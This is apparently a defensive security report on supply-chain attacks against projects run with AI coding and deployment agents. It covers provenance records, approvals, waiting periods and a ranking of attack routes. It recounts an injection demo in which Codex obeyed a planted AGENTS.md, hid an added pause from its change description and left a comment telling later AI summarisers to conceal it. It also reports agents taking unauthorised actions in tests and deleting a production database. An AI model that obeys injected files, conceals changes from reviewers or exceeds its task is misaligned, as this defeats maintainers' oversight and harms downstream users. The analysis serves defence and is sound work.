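Once a malicious package runs, it can also give orders to the agent that installed it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration with OpenAI's Codex. The company's red team wrote a malicious library and used it in a small program that printed a greeting. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting:

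1. Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access. The build step ran the library's code.
2. The library looked for an environment variable that identifies a Codex environment. Without it, the library behaved normally.
3. It wrote its own `AGENTS.md` file in the working directory.
4. Codex loaded the file as project instructions. It added a five-minute pause to the program and left it out of the description of the change.
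5. Following the same file, Codex also added a code comment asking any AI that summarised the change not to mention the pause.

Keeping unmerged instruction files out of the job wouldn't prevent this, because the dependency creates the file later. The comment in step 5 then carries the attack to the next agent, which is the reviewer in the date library's pipeline.

According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI concluded that the attack doesn't add significantly to the risk of a compromised dependency. That is true inside the container, where the library can already read and change everything the agent can. The conclusion is less convincing for changes that leave the container. The library had no internet access and needed no GitHub token of its own, yet a trusted agent submitted its change in a pull request with a harmless description. Staged writes wouldn't stop this, because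 opening a pull request is a permitted change.

NVIDIA describes one scenario and gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack is possible. A simple defence is to record the hashes of all instruction files before installing anything, and stop the job if a file changes or a new one appears. The check has to run outside the agent's container so that the dependency can't tamper with it.

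### What pinning, lock files and disabled scripts stop

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Full commit hash for an action | A moved tag | A bad commit chosen at the start; anything the action downloads |
| Exact version of a package | An automatic move to a malicious new version | A bad version chosen at the start; files added to an old release |
| Lock file with hashes | Any file that differs from the recorded one | A file that was malicious when the team recorded it |
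| Install scripts off | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when a program loads the package |

Pinning an exact version is weaker than pinning a hash because one release on PyPI can consist of several files for different systems. An attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old release that projects had pinned and trusted for years. Vanderlee and Carrera say this happened in the LiteLLM compromise. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases older than 14 days. A lock file with hashes would block the added file however old the release was.

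Lock files depend on the package manager checking them properly. In January 2026 the security company Koi disclosed six flaws, called PackageGate, that let packages bypass lock-file checks and the setting that disables install scripts in four JavaScript package managers. Three of the four fixed them, but npm said users were responsible for vetting what they install, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious VS Code AI Extensions with 1.5 Million Installs Steal Developer Source* (2026). npm's explanation concerned packages fetched from Git repositories, which npm 12 now blocks by default.

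Turning off install scripts would have blocked the unauthorised Cline release and the infected Mistral packages on npm, but not the infected Python package guardrails-ai, whose malicious code ran on import. In the date library's test job, the tests load the libraries moments after installation, so malicious code that runs on import would start only a few seconds later than an install script would. Turning off scripts gives much better protection in a job that installs packages but never runs them.

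None of these settings governs an editor that updates its own extensions. Maintainers have to turn off automatic updates separately.

### How long to wait before installing

A waiting period makes the package manager ignore releases younger than a set age, in the hope that somebody will find any malware before the release is installed. CISA recommends waiting at least three hours, while Vanderlee and Carrera recommend at least 24 hours.

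If a malicious release stays available for T hours and a project waits W hours before installing new releases, the project can install it only during the last T − W hours, or not at all if W is at least as long as T. The next table applies this to releases whose time online is known. For the Cursor extension, it uses the hours given in CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. The time for the Nx packages, which were compromised in a separate attack from the one on Nx Console, comes from BeyondMachines.

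| Malicious release | Time available | Exposure left after 3 hours' wait | Exposure left after 24 hours' wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios, March 2026 | Under 3 hours | None | None |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 20 min | None |
| Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | About 8 hours | About 5 hours | None |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | 11 h 8 min | 8 h 8 min | None |
| First PromptMink payload package, 2025 | At least 12 days | Almost all of it | At least 11 days |
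| Its replacement, to the February 2026 commit | 144 days | Almost all of it | 143 days |

A three-hour wait before installing new releases would have been just long enough to block the attack on axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week. If installations were spread evenly over the time each release was available, the same wait would have prevented 56% of them for the Nx packages and 27% for the Cursor extension. A 24-hour wait would cover all four attacks that ended within a day, but it would cover the one on Cursor only if the editor could apply such a rule to extensions.

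Neither waiting period helps against PromptMink. ReversingLabs had detected the first payload package by 25 September 2025, 12 days before npm removed it. Some harmful AI tools stay available even longer. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that two AI coding extensions with 1.5 million installations were sending every file a developer opened to servers in China. The extensions worked as advertised and were still available in Microsoft's marketplace at the time.

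The table probably makes waiting look better than it is, because we know how long a malicious release lasted only if somebody caught it. The times also come from a period when many projects installed new releases immediately. If everyone waited a day, fewer early victims would notice something wrong, and discovery might take longer. Detection doesn't depend entirely on victims, though, because security companies scan new packages as they appear, and an outside researcher reported the TanStack attack half an hour after the first malicious release. Malware is harder for early users to notice if it stays inactive for a few days, or acts only in a particular environment as NVIDIA's library did.

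Waiting also delays security fixes. With a 24-hour wait, the date library's website stays exposed to a known flaw for an extra day after the fix comes out. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default before proposing a new version. Thoughtworks recommends a faster route for urgent, verified fixes.

If the waiting period for new releases is a setting in the repository, the coding agent can change it in the same pull request that adds a package. Older versions of some package managers also ignore the setting without warning. The team can avoid both problems by having its jobs install only from a private copy of the registry that holds back new releases. A maintainer can then admit an urgent fix early by approving one exact version. She should first look for the flaw in a vulnerability database, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in a package's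 release notes or in an issue.

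## What provenance records and approvals prove at deployment

Before a deployment job installs a new version of a website's date library, it should check that the package came from the library project's own release workflow. The file name and version number can't show this, because anyone who can upload to the registry can choose both. A provenance record can show it, but attackers published malicious packages with valid records in at least three incidents between May and September 2026. Approvals have a similar weakness, because a reviewer may approve one file when the deployment also reads dozens of others.

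### From a digest to a signed record

A digest is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single byte produces a different digest, and nobody has found two different files with the same digest under SHA-256, the usual method. Two parties can therefore confirm that they have the same package by comparing their 64-character digests.

A signature shows who vouches for a digest. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or that the signer was allowed to use the key.

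Provenance records usually follow a format from in-toto, an open-source project for documenting the steps of a software supply chain. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which lists files and their digests, and a predicate, which contains the claim about those files. For provenance, the predicate describes the build. Its layout comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. A record for the date library would contain these fields, among others:

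| Field | Value for the date library | What a comparison prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The package's name and digest | Somebody swapping the file after the build |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted runners | A build on the attacker's own machine |
| Build type | GitHub's workflow format | Misreading the parameters |
| External parameters | The repository, the release workflow and the default branch | A build from a fork, or by a different workflow |
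| Resolved dependencies | The commit that the job built | Nothing by itself, but it shows which source to inspect |

Signing such a record used to require a long-lived private key, which the project had to store and a thief could steal. Sigstore, a public signing service, removes the need for one:

1. The release job creates a new pair of keys and asks GitHub for an identity token.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the workflow for a few minutes.
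3. The job signs the record and throws the private key away.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log, which anyone can search.

An attacker then finds no signing key in the project's settings, but code that obtains the job's identity token can both sign and publish as the release workflow.

Any workflow on GitHub can get a certificate this way, including one in an attacker's own repository. *Verified Builds*, a guide to these tools, warns that a policy that checks only for a valid signature accepts anything signed by anyone.

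### The SLSA build levels

How much a record is worth also depends on how well the build platform protects it. SLSA's *Build* specification defines four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how somebody built the package, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
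| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2. GitHub users can reach Level 3 by running the build in a shared reusable workflow instead of one that each developer writes. In its analysis of the TanStack attack, SLSA (2026) points out that this doesn't remove the need for trust, because the team now has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

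### The deployment check

A record protects nobody until something checks it. The verification rules in SLSA's *Build* specification lead to this procedure for the date library:

1. Compute the digest of the downloaded package.
2. Verify the record's signature against a list of signers and builders that the team trusts.
3. Check that the digest from step 1 appears in the record's subject.
4. Compare the builder, repository, branch, workflow and parameters with the team's policy. Treat any unrecognised parameter as a mismatch.
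5. Admit the package if every comparison succeeds. Refuse it if one fails or there is no record.

The job then has to install the copy it checked. If it downloads the package again by name, it may receive a different file.

SLSA describes three ways to set the expected values in step 4's policy. A user can accept the first version of a package and check later versions for differences, the package's producer can publish the values, or the source repository can define them. The date library's team both produces and deploys the package, so it can write the values down itself. It should keep them outside the repository, where the coding agent can't edit them.

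SLSA recommends that a registry run this check when somebody uploads a package, since every user then benefits. But the registry's check can't protect users if an attacker controls the registry, so the deployment job should repeat it.

At Level 2, passing the check proves only that the package matches, byte for byte, the file described in a record signed with the identity of the date library's release workflow, and that the record names a commit on the default branch. Malicious code inside the release job may have made the package and signed the record itself. At Level 3, passing also shows that the platform built the package from that commit without interference from other builds.

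Neither level shows that the code in the commit is safe or that a maintainer wanted it there. SLSA's verification rules assume an attacker who can start builds and upload packages but can't write to the source repository. That assumption fails in the example pipeline, because a stranger who misleads the coding and review agents can get code onto the default branch.

### GHAPPIER: a valid record for a malicious commit

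On 9 September 2026 an attacker with write access to a repository published malware through the project's own release workflow. The package was `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, a tool server for agents, and the security company CloudSEK named the malware GHAPPIER. Infosecurity Magazine gives CloudSEK's account:

1. The attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes and could push straight to the main branch. CloudSEK couldn't establish how, but suspects malware on a developer's computer.
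2. The attacker changed three lines so that any push to the main branch started the release workflow.
3. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone's involvement.
4. The first malicious version, 0.2.20, was faulty and wouldn't install.
5. The next one, 0.2.21, contained the malware and remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes. The malware ran when a user started the tool server, so turning off install scripts gave no protection.

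The workflow published through trusted publishing, and Sigstore's log contains a valid record naming the attacker's commit. The deployment check would have admitted this package because its digest matched, its signature was genuine, and the expected workflow had built it in the expected repository on GitHub's runners. CloudSEK found no exploit of GitHub or npm in the attack. Because npm accepted releases from the repository's workflow, anyone who could push to the repository could in effect publish the package.

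The month before, an attacker had used the same approach on a much larger target, keyv, a caching library with about 127 million downloads a week. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes how the attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, pushed malicious code to the main branch and made a release that carried valid provenance. Within hours, the worm in that release had spread to more than 1,280 packages.

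### TanStack: a valid record for a clean commit

The malicious TanStack packages also had valid provenance records, although the attacker never wrote to the main branch. Code from the poisoned cache took the release job's identity token and used it to sign and publish. The records correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so they would have passed a policy check.

The Hacker News quotes the security company StepSecurity as saying that these were Build Level 3 records. SLSA disputes this. The project has an interest in showing that its highest level didn't fail, but its specification supports its position. Level 3 forbids one build from placing files in a cache that another build uses, and GitHub's shared cache allowed that.

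The same article quotes an Endor Labs researcher who blamed TanStack's publishing settings for trusting the whole repository instead of one protected branch and workflow. But if the provenance records named the release workflow on the main branch, as SLSA reports, the narrower setting would have accepted the packages too.

The TanStack records are less useful to an investigator than the GHAPPIER record, which leads to a commit containing the attacker's changes. The TanStack records lead to ordinary commits by maintainers because the malicious code came from the cache, not the source.

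Independent rebuilding would expose that difference. Someone else builds the package from the same commit on separate machines and compares the digests. A rebuild of a TanStack package would have come out clean and failed to match the published file. This works only for reproducible builds, which produce the same bytes from the same source. Many projects would first have to remove timestamps and other sources of variation. A rebuild of GHAPPIER would have matched, because the malware was in the source.

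Another, simpler warning sign at TanStack was that both release runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm while they ran. SLSA notes that the standard checking tools ignore a run's outcome, and estimates that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. An attacker whose code let the tests pass would avoid that alert.

### What a stricter policy can refuse

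SLSA handles such cases by treating the record as evidence and using a policy to determine whether that evidence is good enough. If the record names the commit, the policy can include requirements for how the commit got into the repository.

Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which covers records about the source itself, such as whether branch protection was on, who took part in a change and whether the change met the review rules. A policy that requires a second person's review would have blocked GHAPPIER and keyv if, as the reports suggest, each attacker pushed directly from one account. It would not have blocked TanStack's packages, because the commits recorded for them were legitimate.

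For the date library, the reviewer must be a person, because an attacker can mislead the review agent. The rule is also hard for small projects to follow, since a sole maintainer has nobody to review her changes.

A team can also treat changes to the release workflow more strictly than changes to code. CloudSEK recommends an alert when somebody edits the workflow's triggers. In the GHAPPIER attack, that alert would have come 14 minutes before the workflow could publish, so it would have helped only if the maintainer saw it and acted in that time. Automatic refusal is more reliable. The check can fetch the release workflow at the commit named in the record, compute its digest, and refuse the package unless a maintainer has approved that version of the file.

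npm offers a restriction that an attacker can't remove by editing the repository. According to @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026), a project can limit its trusted publishing configuration to staged publishing, so that npm rejects any attempt by the workflow to publish directly. The rewritten GHAPPIER workflow could then have placed its package in the queue but not released it.

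The policy also has to identify the repository correctly. Help Net Security reports that when Bloom Security's researchers tested the npm flaw involving abandoned repository names, their release carried a valid provenance record naming the repository they controlled. A policy that still listed the old name would have accepted the release. GitHub's identity token also contains the repository's permanent numeric ID, so a check that can obtain the ID should compare that instead of the name.

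### An approved file and the files behind it

Approving the release workflow by its digest protects only that file. Most workflows also run scripts and load settings from elsewhere in the repository, and a change to any of these can alter what the workflow does.

Suppose the date library's deployment workflow, `deploy.yml`, uses Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. The workflow runs Terraform on `main.tf`, which loads a directory called `modules/iam` that sets the website's cloud permissions. A maintainer reads and approves `deploy.yml`, and the gate stores its digest. Before the deployment starts, somebody edits a file in `modules/iam` to let the website overwrite its own backups. The gate hashes `deploy.yml`, which hasn't changed, so the digest matches the stored one and the deployment goes ahead.

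*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies this gap. For a repository in state R and a task t, it defines the authority set A(R, t) as all the repository files that the task is configured to read. The binding S is the set of files whose contents the approval fixes. An approval is sound if S contains every file in A(R, t), and exact if S equals A(R, t).

In the example, A(R, t) consists of `deploy.yml`, `main.tf` and the contents of `modules/iam`:

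- If S is `deploy.yml` alone, the approval is unsound.
- If S also includes `main.tf`, it is still unsound, because the permissions can change.
- If S contains all of A(R, t), the approval is exact.
- If S also includes the README, the approval is sound but not exact, and correcting a typo in the README would cancel it.

Terraform loads every configuration file in a directory, so an attacker could add a malicious file without changing the existing ones. The approval therefore has to specify exactly which files `modules/iam` may contain, as well as their contents.

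Hossen tried the attack on local copies of two public repositories. In the first, he left the approved deployment workflow unchanged and edited a Terraform file so that a role with read access to a storage bucket could also write to it. In the second, he changed one line in a settings file, which lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, while a check on the full authority set rejected them.

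### How often the other files change

Hossen also examined the history of 20 public repositories to see how often such changes happen in ordinary work. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would have missed the change.

None of these commits was an attack, but they show how often an approval of one file goes out of date unnoticed. An attacker's edit would have many such ordinary changes to hide among. The percentage is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share is 43.6%. Hossen chose repositories whose approved files rely on others, so the figure doesn't describe projects in general.

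The worst case was workflows that deployed software from separate charts, templates or infrastructure files, where the approved file stayed the same in 145 of 184 relevant commits. When a script generated the workflow, the approved file stayed the same in 1 of 24, because the script and its output usually changed together.

### One file, a file set, a manifest or a commit

| What the approval fixes | Sound | Exact | Catches the edit to `modules/iam` | When the team must approve again |
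|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file | Only if the task reads no other file | Same condition | No | When that file changes (246 of 5,251 commits in the study) |
| A set of files | If the set includes everything the task reads | If it includes nothing else | Yes | When any file in the set changes (542 of 5,251, if the set is exact) |
| A manifest, which is a file listing other files and their digests | If the list is complete | If the list has nothing extra | Yes, if the list covers the directory | When the manifest or a listed file changes |
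| A whole commit | Always | Only if the task reads every file | Yes | At every new commit |

For a single deployment, approving a whole commit is the best choice because nobody has to work out which files matter, and the job runs that commit. But the job must fetch the commit by its hash. Hossen notes that some workflows wait for a reviewer and then fetch a branch by name, so they run whatever the branch contains by then.

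Tying a standing approval, such as permission for the deployment agent to roll back a canary without asking, to a commit doesn't work, because the approval would expire with the next commit, even one that only corrected the documentation. Tying it to a set of files works better. In the study, approvals tied to the exact set would have needed renewal on about one commit in ten.

Coding ag
 harnesses often rely on approvals weaker than anything in the table. In Codex and Claude Code, the user can create an allow rule that lets the agent repeat a command without asking. The rule matches the command's text but doesn't tie the approval to the contents of any file. If a maintainer creates an allow rule for `./deploy.sh`, the agent can rewrite the script and run it again without asking.

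### Whether agents can name the files

A team might ask a coding agent to list the files that an approval should cover, since the agent has already read the repository. Hossen tested this in June 2026 with Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both agents had to produce an approval record for each of four tasks: a Terraform deployment, a Helm deployment, a policy decision, and a control task that needed only one file. He compared the results with file sets that he had checked by hand.

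When the record could hold a set of files, it covered every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs. Only 24 of those sets were exact, and the other 35 included extra files, often a whole directory. Including extra files is safe but leads to unnecessary approval requests.

All three failures came from Claude Code on the Terraform task. In one, the agent wrote file paths in the wrong format, so a checker would have rejected the record. The other two records were more dangerous because they covered five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, but had correct digests and looked just like good records. A gate that accepted them would have let anyone change the cloud permissions after approval.

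Claude Code produced four different sets in eight runs of that task with the same files and prompt. A team that tested it once could easily have concluded it was reliable. Newer models may do better, but nobody can tell from a single record whether its list is complete.

The agents were no better at recognising when they needed a set. Hossen told them to raise a flag if a one-file record wasn't enough. They did so in 44 of 48 runs where the task read several files, but also in 15 of 16 control runs, where one file was enough.

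Hossen therefore recommends that the gate compute the digest itself and get the list of files from a source it can check. Terraform can save a plan that includes the configuration it was made from, so the job can apply exactly the plan that a reviewer approved. The team can also keep a reviewed manifest or cover whole directories, though in two of the three tasks that read several files, one necessary file was outside the obvious directories. The agent's list is still useful for comparison, since it may include a file that the team forgot.

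### What each approval in the pipeline covers

| Approval | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The review agent approves a pull request | The review job's token posted an approval | Whether something in the pull request misled the agent |
| A maintainer approves a pull request | Somebody with her account accepted the changes at that commit | Later commits, unless GitHub cancels the approval when somebody pushes |
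| A named reviewer approves a production job | This run may continue | Any file that the job fetches by branch name afterwards |
| An allow rule in a harness | The user accepted this command text before | The contents of the files the command reads |
| A maintainer releases a staged npm package | Somebody with her account and second factor released that exact file | Whether she examined it |

A person's approval is also only as reliable as the information she sees on the screen. Hossen cites security companies' reports of coding agents that asked permission to write to one file, but a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) sent the approved write elsewhere.

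### A gate that relies on no agent's word

For the date library, the team can combine these checks in a script that runs before the deployment job gets the production cloud role. The script and its policy belong in a separate repository that none of the agents can write to. The cloud role's trust policy should accept only the workflow that runs this script, so that the deployment agent can't bypass the check. The agent can request a deployment, but the script finds the latest release itself and ignores any reasons the agent gives.

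1. Download the package and run the deployment check, using the repository's permanent number where it is available.
2. Ask GitHub for the outcome of the release run named in the record. Refuse the package if the run failed or hasn't finished.
3. Confirm that the commit is on the default branch and that a maintainer other than its author approved the final version of the pull request. Don't count approvals from apps or job tokens.
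4. Compare the release and deployment workflows, and the files they read, with the versions that a maintainer last approved for deployment. If any have changed, ask her to approve the new commit.
5. Rebuild the package from the commit on a fresh runner without a cache, and compare the digests.
6. Deploy the checked package as a canary, using workflow and Terraform files from the approved commit. Promote it only if error rates stay within the fixed limits in the policy.

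A broken website can't wait for a rebuild, so rollback needs a faster route. The gate can keep the digest of the last version that passed and let the agent return only to that version. If the agent could choose any old version, an attacker might get it to restore one with a known security flaw.

| Attack | Where the gate refuses it |
|---|---|
| Package from a repository that reused an old name | Step 1 |
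| TanStack, where the release run failed | Step 2 |
| GHAPPIER and keyv, where one account pushed directly | Step 3 |
| An edit to `modules/iam` after approval | Step 4 |
| A TanStack-style attack that lets the tests pass | Step 5, if the build is reproducible |

Step 5, the rebuild, takes the most resources, and the team could leave it until last. The release job already builds without a cache and publishes from a separate job, which removes the route attackers used against TanStack. The rebuild would still catch other interference during the build, such as malware on the release runner.

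This gate protects the website, but by the time it runs, other developers may have installed the package from npm. To protect them, the team should run steps 2 to 5 on the built package before a maintainer releases it from npm's staging queue. The maintainer then knows that the file matches reviewed source, which she couldn't tell by looking at the package.

The gate can't detect harmful code that a maintainer has read and approved. It also can't detect an attacker who controls two maintainers' accounts, since one can approve the other's changes. If the lock file lists a malicious library, the release build and the rebuild both include it, so their digests match. The gate also relies on GitHub's records of who approved a change and how a run ended, so a compromise of GitHub would defeat it.

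A deployment depends on some things outside the repository. The authority set leaves out the runner's system image, programs that an action downloads while it runs, and settings changed by hand in the cloud account. The canary release may reveal a fault in one of these, but its error-rate limit won't stop malicious code that copies data without causing errors.

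## Which supply-chain compromises are most plausible

On present evidence, an attacker is most likely to compromise a project like the date library through a stolen credential or a package that the project installs. Experiments suggest that injected text could lead a chain of agents to merge and ship malicious code, but there is no confirmed real case. This difference in evidence matters when a team can't build every control at once.

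This section ranks eight routes to a compromise, mainly by how often each has worked outside a laboratory. The evidence on frequency therefore comes before the ranking.

### A campaign with a known success rate

Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* covers the failed attempts as well as the victims of prt-scan, a campaign that began on 11 March 2026. Reports of attacks usually count only the victims. One attacker used six GitHub accounts to open well over 500 pull requests, looking for workflows that run a fork's code under `pull_request_target`. The last account opened more than 475 of the pull requests in 26 hours, with malicious code adapted to each project's programming language. Wiz infers from the speed and the adaptation that the attacker used AI.

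Fewer than 10% of the roughly 450 attempts Wiz analysed succeeded. Most successes were against hobby projects and exposed only a short-lived GitHub token. The attacker also got AWS keys or tokens for other hosting services in a few cases, and compromised at least two npm packages. Sentry, NixOS and other large projects blocked the attack by requiring approval for first-time contributors, limiting who could start the workflow, or running it only when certain files changed.

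Even a 9% success rate would mean about 40 compromises, and the attacker needed only free accounts. An earlier AI-driven campaign, hackerbot-claw, ran its code in more than half of the repositories it targeted, according to Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026). But Wiz counts only seven successful attacks by hackerbot-claw, so that campaign probably had far fewer targets. Success rates depend on how attackers pick targets as well as on the defences. Both campaigns took place before GitHub's fetch action began refusing forks' code in privileged workflows.

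Even the number of attempts varies by source. SafeDep's *prt-scan* counted just over 256 pull requests from the account, while Wiz counted 475 from the same account. The first public reports missed the campaign's first three weeks.

The pwn requests in prt-scan are a way into a project rather than one of the eight routes. An attacker can use them to steal a credential or, as at TanStack, to poison a cache.

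### How rare injected text is on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets and eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, such as a triage result. The other 16 tried to use the agent for something else, such as starring the attacker's repositories.

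The risk is higher for well-known projects. Nineteen of the attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 24 addressed a particular agent the project ran. The count also excludes visible text, so it would not include an attack through an issue title like the one Khan described for Cline.

Perhaps few of these attempts worked. When the researchers replayed them offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. But on 10 November 2026, the text of 34 of the 43 attacks was still where the attacker had put it, unedited.

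The study also shows why automated counts need checking. After the researchers removed text from projects' own templates, their AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks. Manual review confirmed only 32 of those and found 11 attacks that the classifier had put in another category.

### What incident counts measure

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and analysed the 199 that they could verify and that met their criteria. Seventy-two of those caused harm in real use. Of these 72, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on released products were prompt injections.

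Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations also make up most of the records analysed in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), at 285 of 487, and only five of those 285 involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry can't provide failure rates, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without an incident. Among records where a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm, but excluding the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%.

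Studies of package registries can offer better denominators. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports that a detector tested on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, or about one in every 1,000 packages tested. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes 219 newly discovered malicious packages with 39,420 downloads in three months. These figures don't show how many projects ran the malware in a job that held credentials.

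Security vendors publish the largest numbers, and they sell protection against the attacks they count:

- **Wiz** found over 30,000 repositories of data stolen by a later version of the Shai-Hulud worm. But Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* counts only about 400 distinct files of workflow secrets among them.
- **Pluto Security** gives estimates of more than 1,000 compromised environments and about 500,000 stolen credentials for TeamPCP's campaign.
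- **Aikido** counted the 1,835 repositories in which wfx-loot ran.

The Aikido figure is the most useful for a threat model because it comes with the number of attempts and a visible sign of success. Estimates of stolen credentials may include duplicates and keys that no longer work.

### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards against misuse switched off, took the other two. AISI said in its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’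 during cyber testing* adds that neither model is on sale in the configuration tested. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

During an OpenAI test in July 2026, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which reported that the attack had reached internal datasets and service credentials, according to Wang, Alam and colleagues.

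Agents in these tests were working on hacking tasks, so AISI's 8% rate doesn't apply to a release agent. Everyday incidents are a better guide. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests, each based on the cause given in its report, and nearly all had a matching version without that cause. Five recent models repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of runs when the cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was removed.

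One of these tests recreated a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. In the test, an agent fixes a small bug and runs the project's tests, which use the same database as the live site. The models wiped the production records in about half the runs. The percentages come from situations already known to cause trouble, so they overstate how often agents fail at ordinary work. But the results show that a competent agent can do serious damage while following its instructions if its job has access to production.

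### What the record leaves out

The record of past attacks is biased towards those that somebody noticed. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole AWS credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Outsiders can't count attacks in private repositories, and Help Net Security reports that the wfx-loot script had settings for such repositories.

This bias probably affects some routes more than others. A worm that publishes hundreds of packages attracts attention within hours. If an attacker used an issue to get a coding agent to weaken a security check, the result might look like an ordinary bug, and there would be no stolen credential to trace. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence that this route hasn't been used than it would be for a worm.

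Demonstrations don't measure how many people are trying an attack or how many projects would be vulnerable to it. RELAY-1, for example, shows that a chain of agents can ship malicious code in a simulated deployment, but its success rates come from one scenario chosen by a researcher.

### The ranking

Each route gets a score on five scales, and a higher score is always more worrying.

| Scale | Scores |
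|---|---|
| Real cases | 0: demonstrations or attempts only; 1: one probable case; 2: one confirmed case; 3: several; 4: hundreds of projects or packages affected |
| Access needed | 1: write access to the project; 2: control of something it installs; 3: an ordinary account, or no attacker |
| Separate failures needed after that | 1: three or more; 2: two; 3: one |
| Reach | 1: one machine or data store; 2: one project's code, credentials or production; 3: other projects that install its releases |
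| Time to detection | 1: within an hour; 2: within a day; 3: longer |

The table ranks compromises first by real cases, because the other four scales mostly describe what could happen. The total of those four scores is only used to break ties. If there is no case from which to judge detection, the table gives the middle score with a question mark.

| Route | Real cases | Access | Failures | Reach | Detection | Total of last four |
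|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stolen credential used to edit a workflow | 4: wfx-loot ran in at least 1,835 repositories | 1: a token that can write | 3: one account can change a workflow without review | 3: wfx-loot's script got into published packages | 3: wfx-loot deleted its traces, and most owners left its test pull requests open | 10 |
| 2. Compromised third-party component | 4: the keyv worm spread to over 1,280 packages | 2: a supplier's release, or a new package that somebody installs | 3: a job with credentials loads it | 3: worms publish through their victims | 2: often within a day in known cases | 10 |
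| 3. Compromised agent tool or instruction file | 3: Cursor's Claude Code extension, a GHAPPIER tool server and others | 2: control of the tool | 3: a developer or job loads it | 2: a developer's credentials and repositories | 2: the Cursor extension lasted 11 hours | 9 |
| 4. Agent exceeding its task | 3: 62 incidents with real harm and no attacker | 3: no attacker needed | 2: the agent makes a mistake, and its permissions allow the harm | 1: often lost data in one place | 2: lost data is obvious, but AISI's incident lasted from 25 to 28 July | 8 |
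| 5. Poisoned cache | 2: TanStack is confirmed, Cline only probable | 3: an account | 1: a job runs outside code, can write to the cache, and shares it with the release | 3: 84 malicious versions at TanStack | 2: about eight hours after the poisoning | 9 |
| 6. Injected text that leaks a credential | 1: Cline is a probable case | 3: an account | 2: the agent obeys, and its job exposes a credential | 2: one project's keys and tokens | 3: most known attack texts were still in place in November | 10 |
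| 7. Injected text that gets code merged and shipped | 0: simulations such as RELAY-1 | 3: an account | 1: the coding agent, the reviewer and the release checks all fail | 3: everyone who installs the release | 2?: no case to measure | 9 |
| 8. Edit after approval | 0: tests on copies of repositories | 1: write access | 2: the approval omits a file, and nobody reviews the edit | 2: one project's cloud permissions | 2?: no case to measure | 7 |

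Help Net Security is the source for two details in the first row: that automated publishing carried the wfx-loot script into a PHP package and a Go module, and that 92% of the campaign's test pull requests were still open when Aikido counted them.

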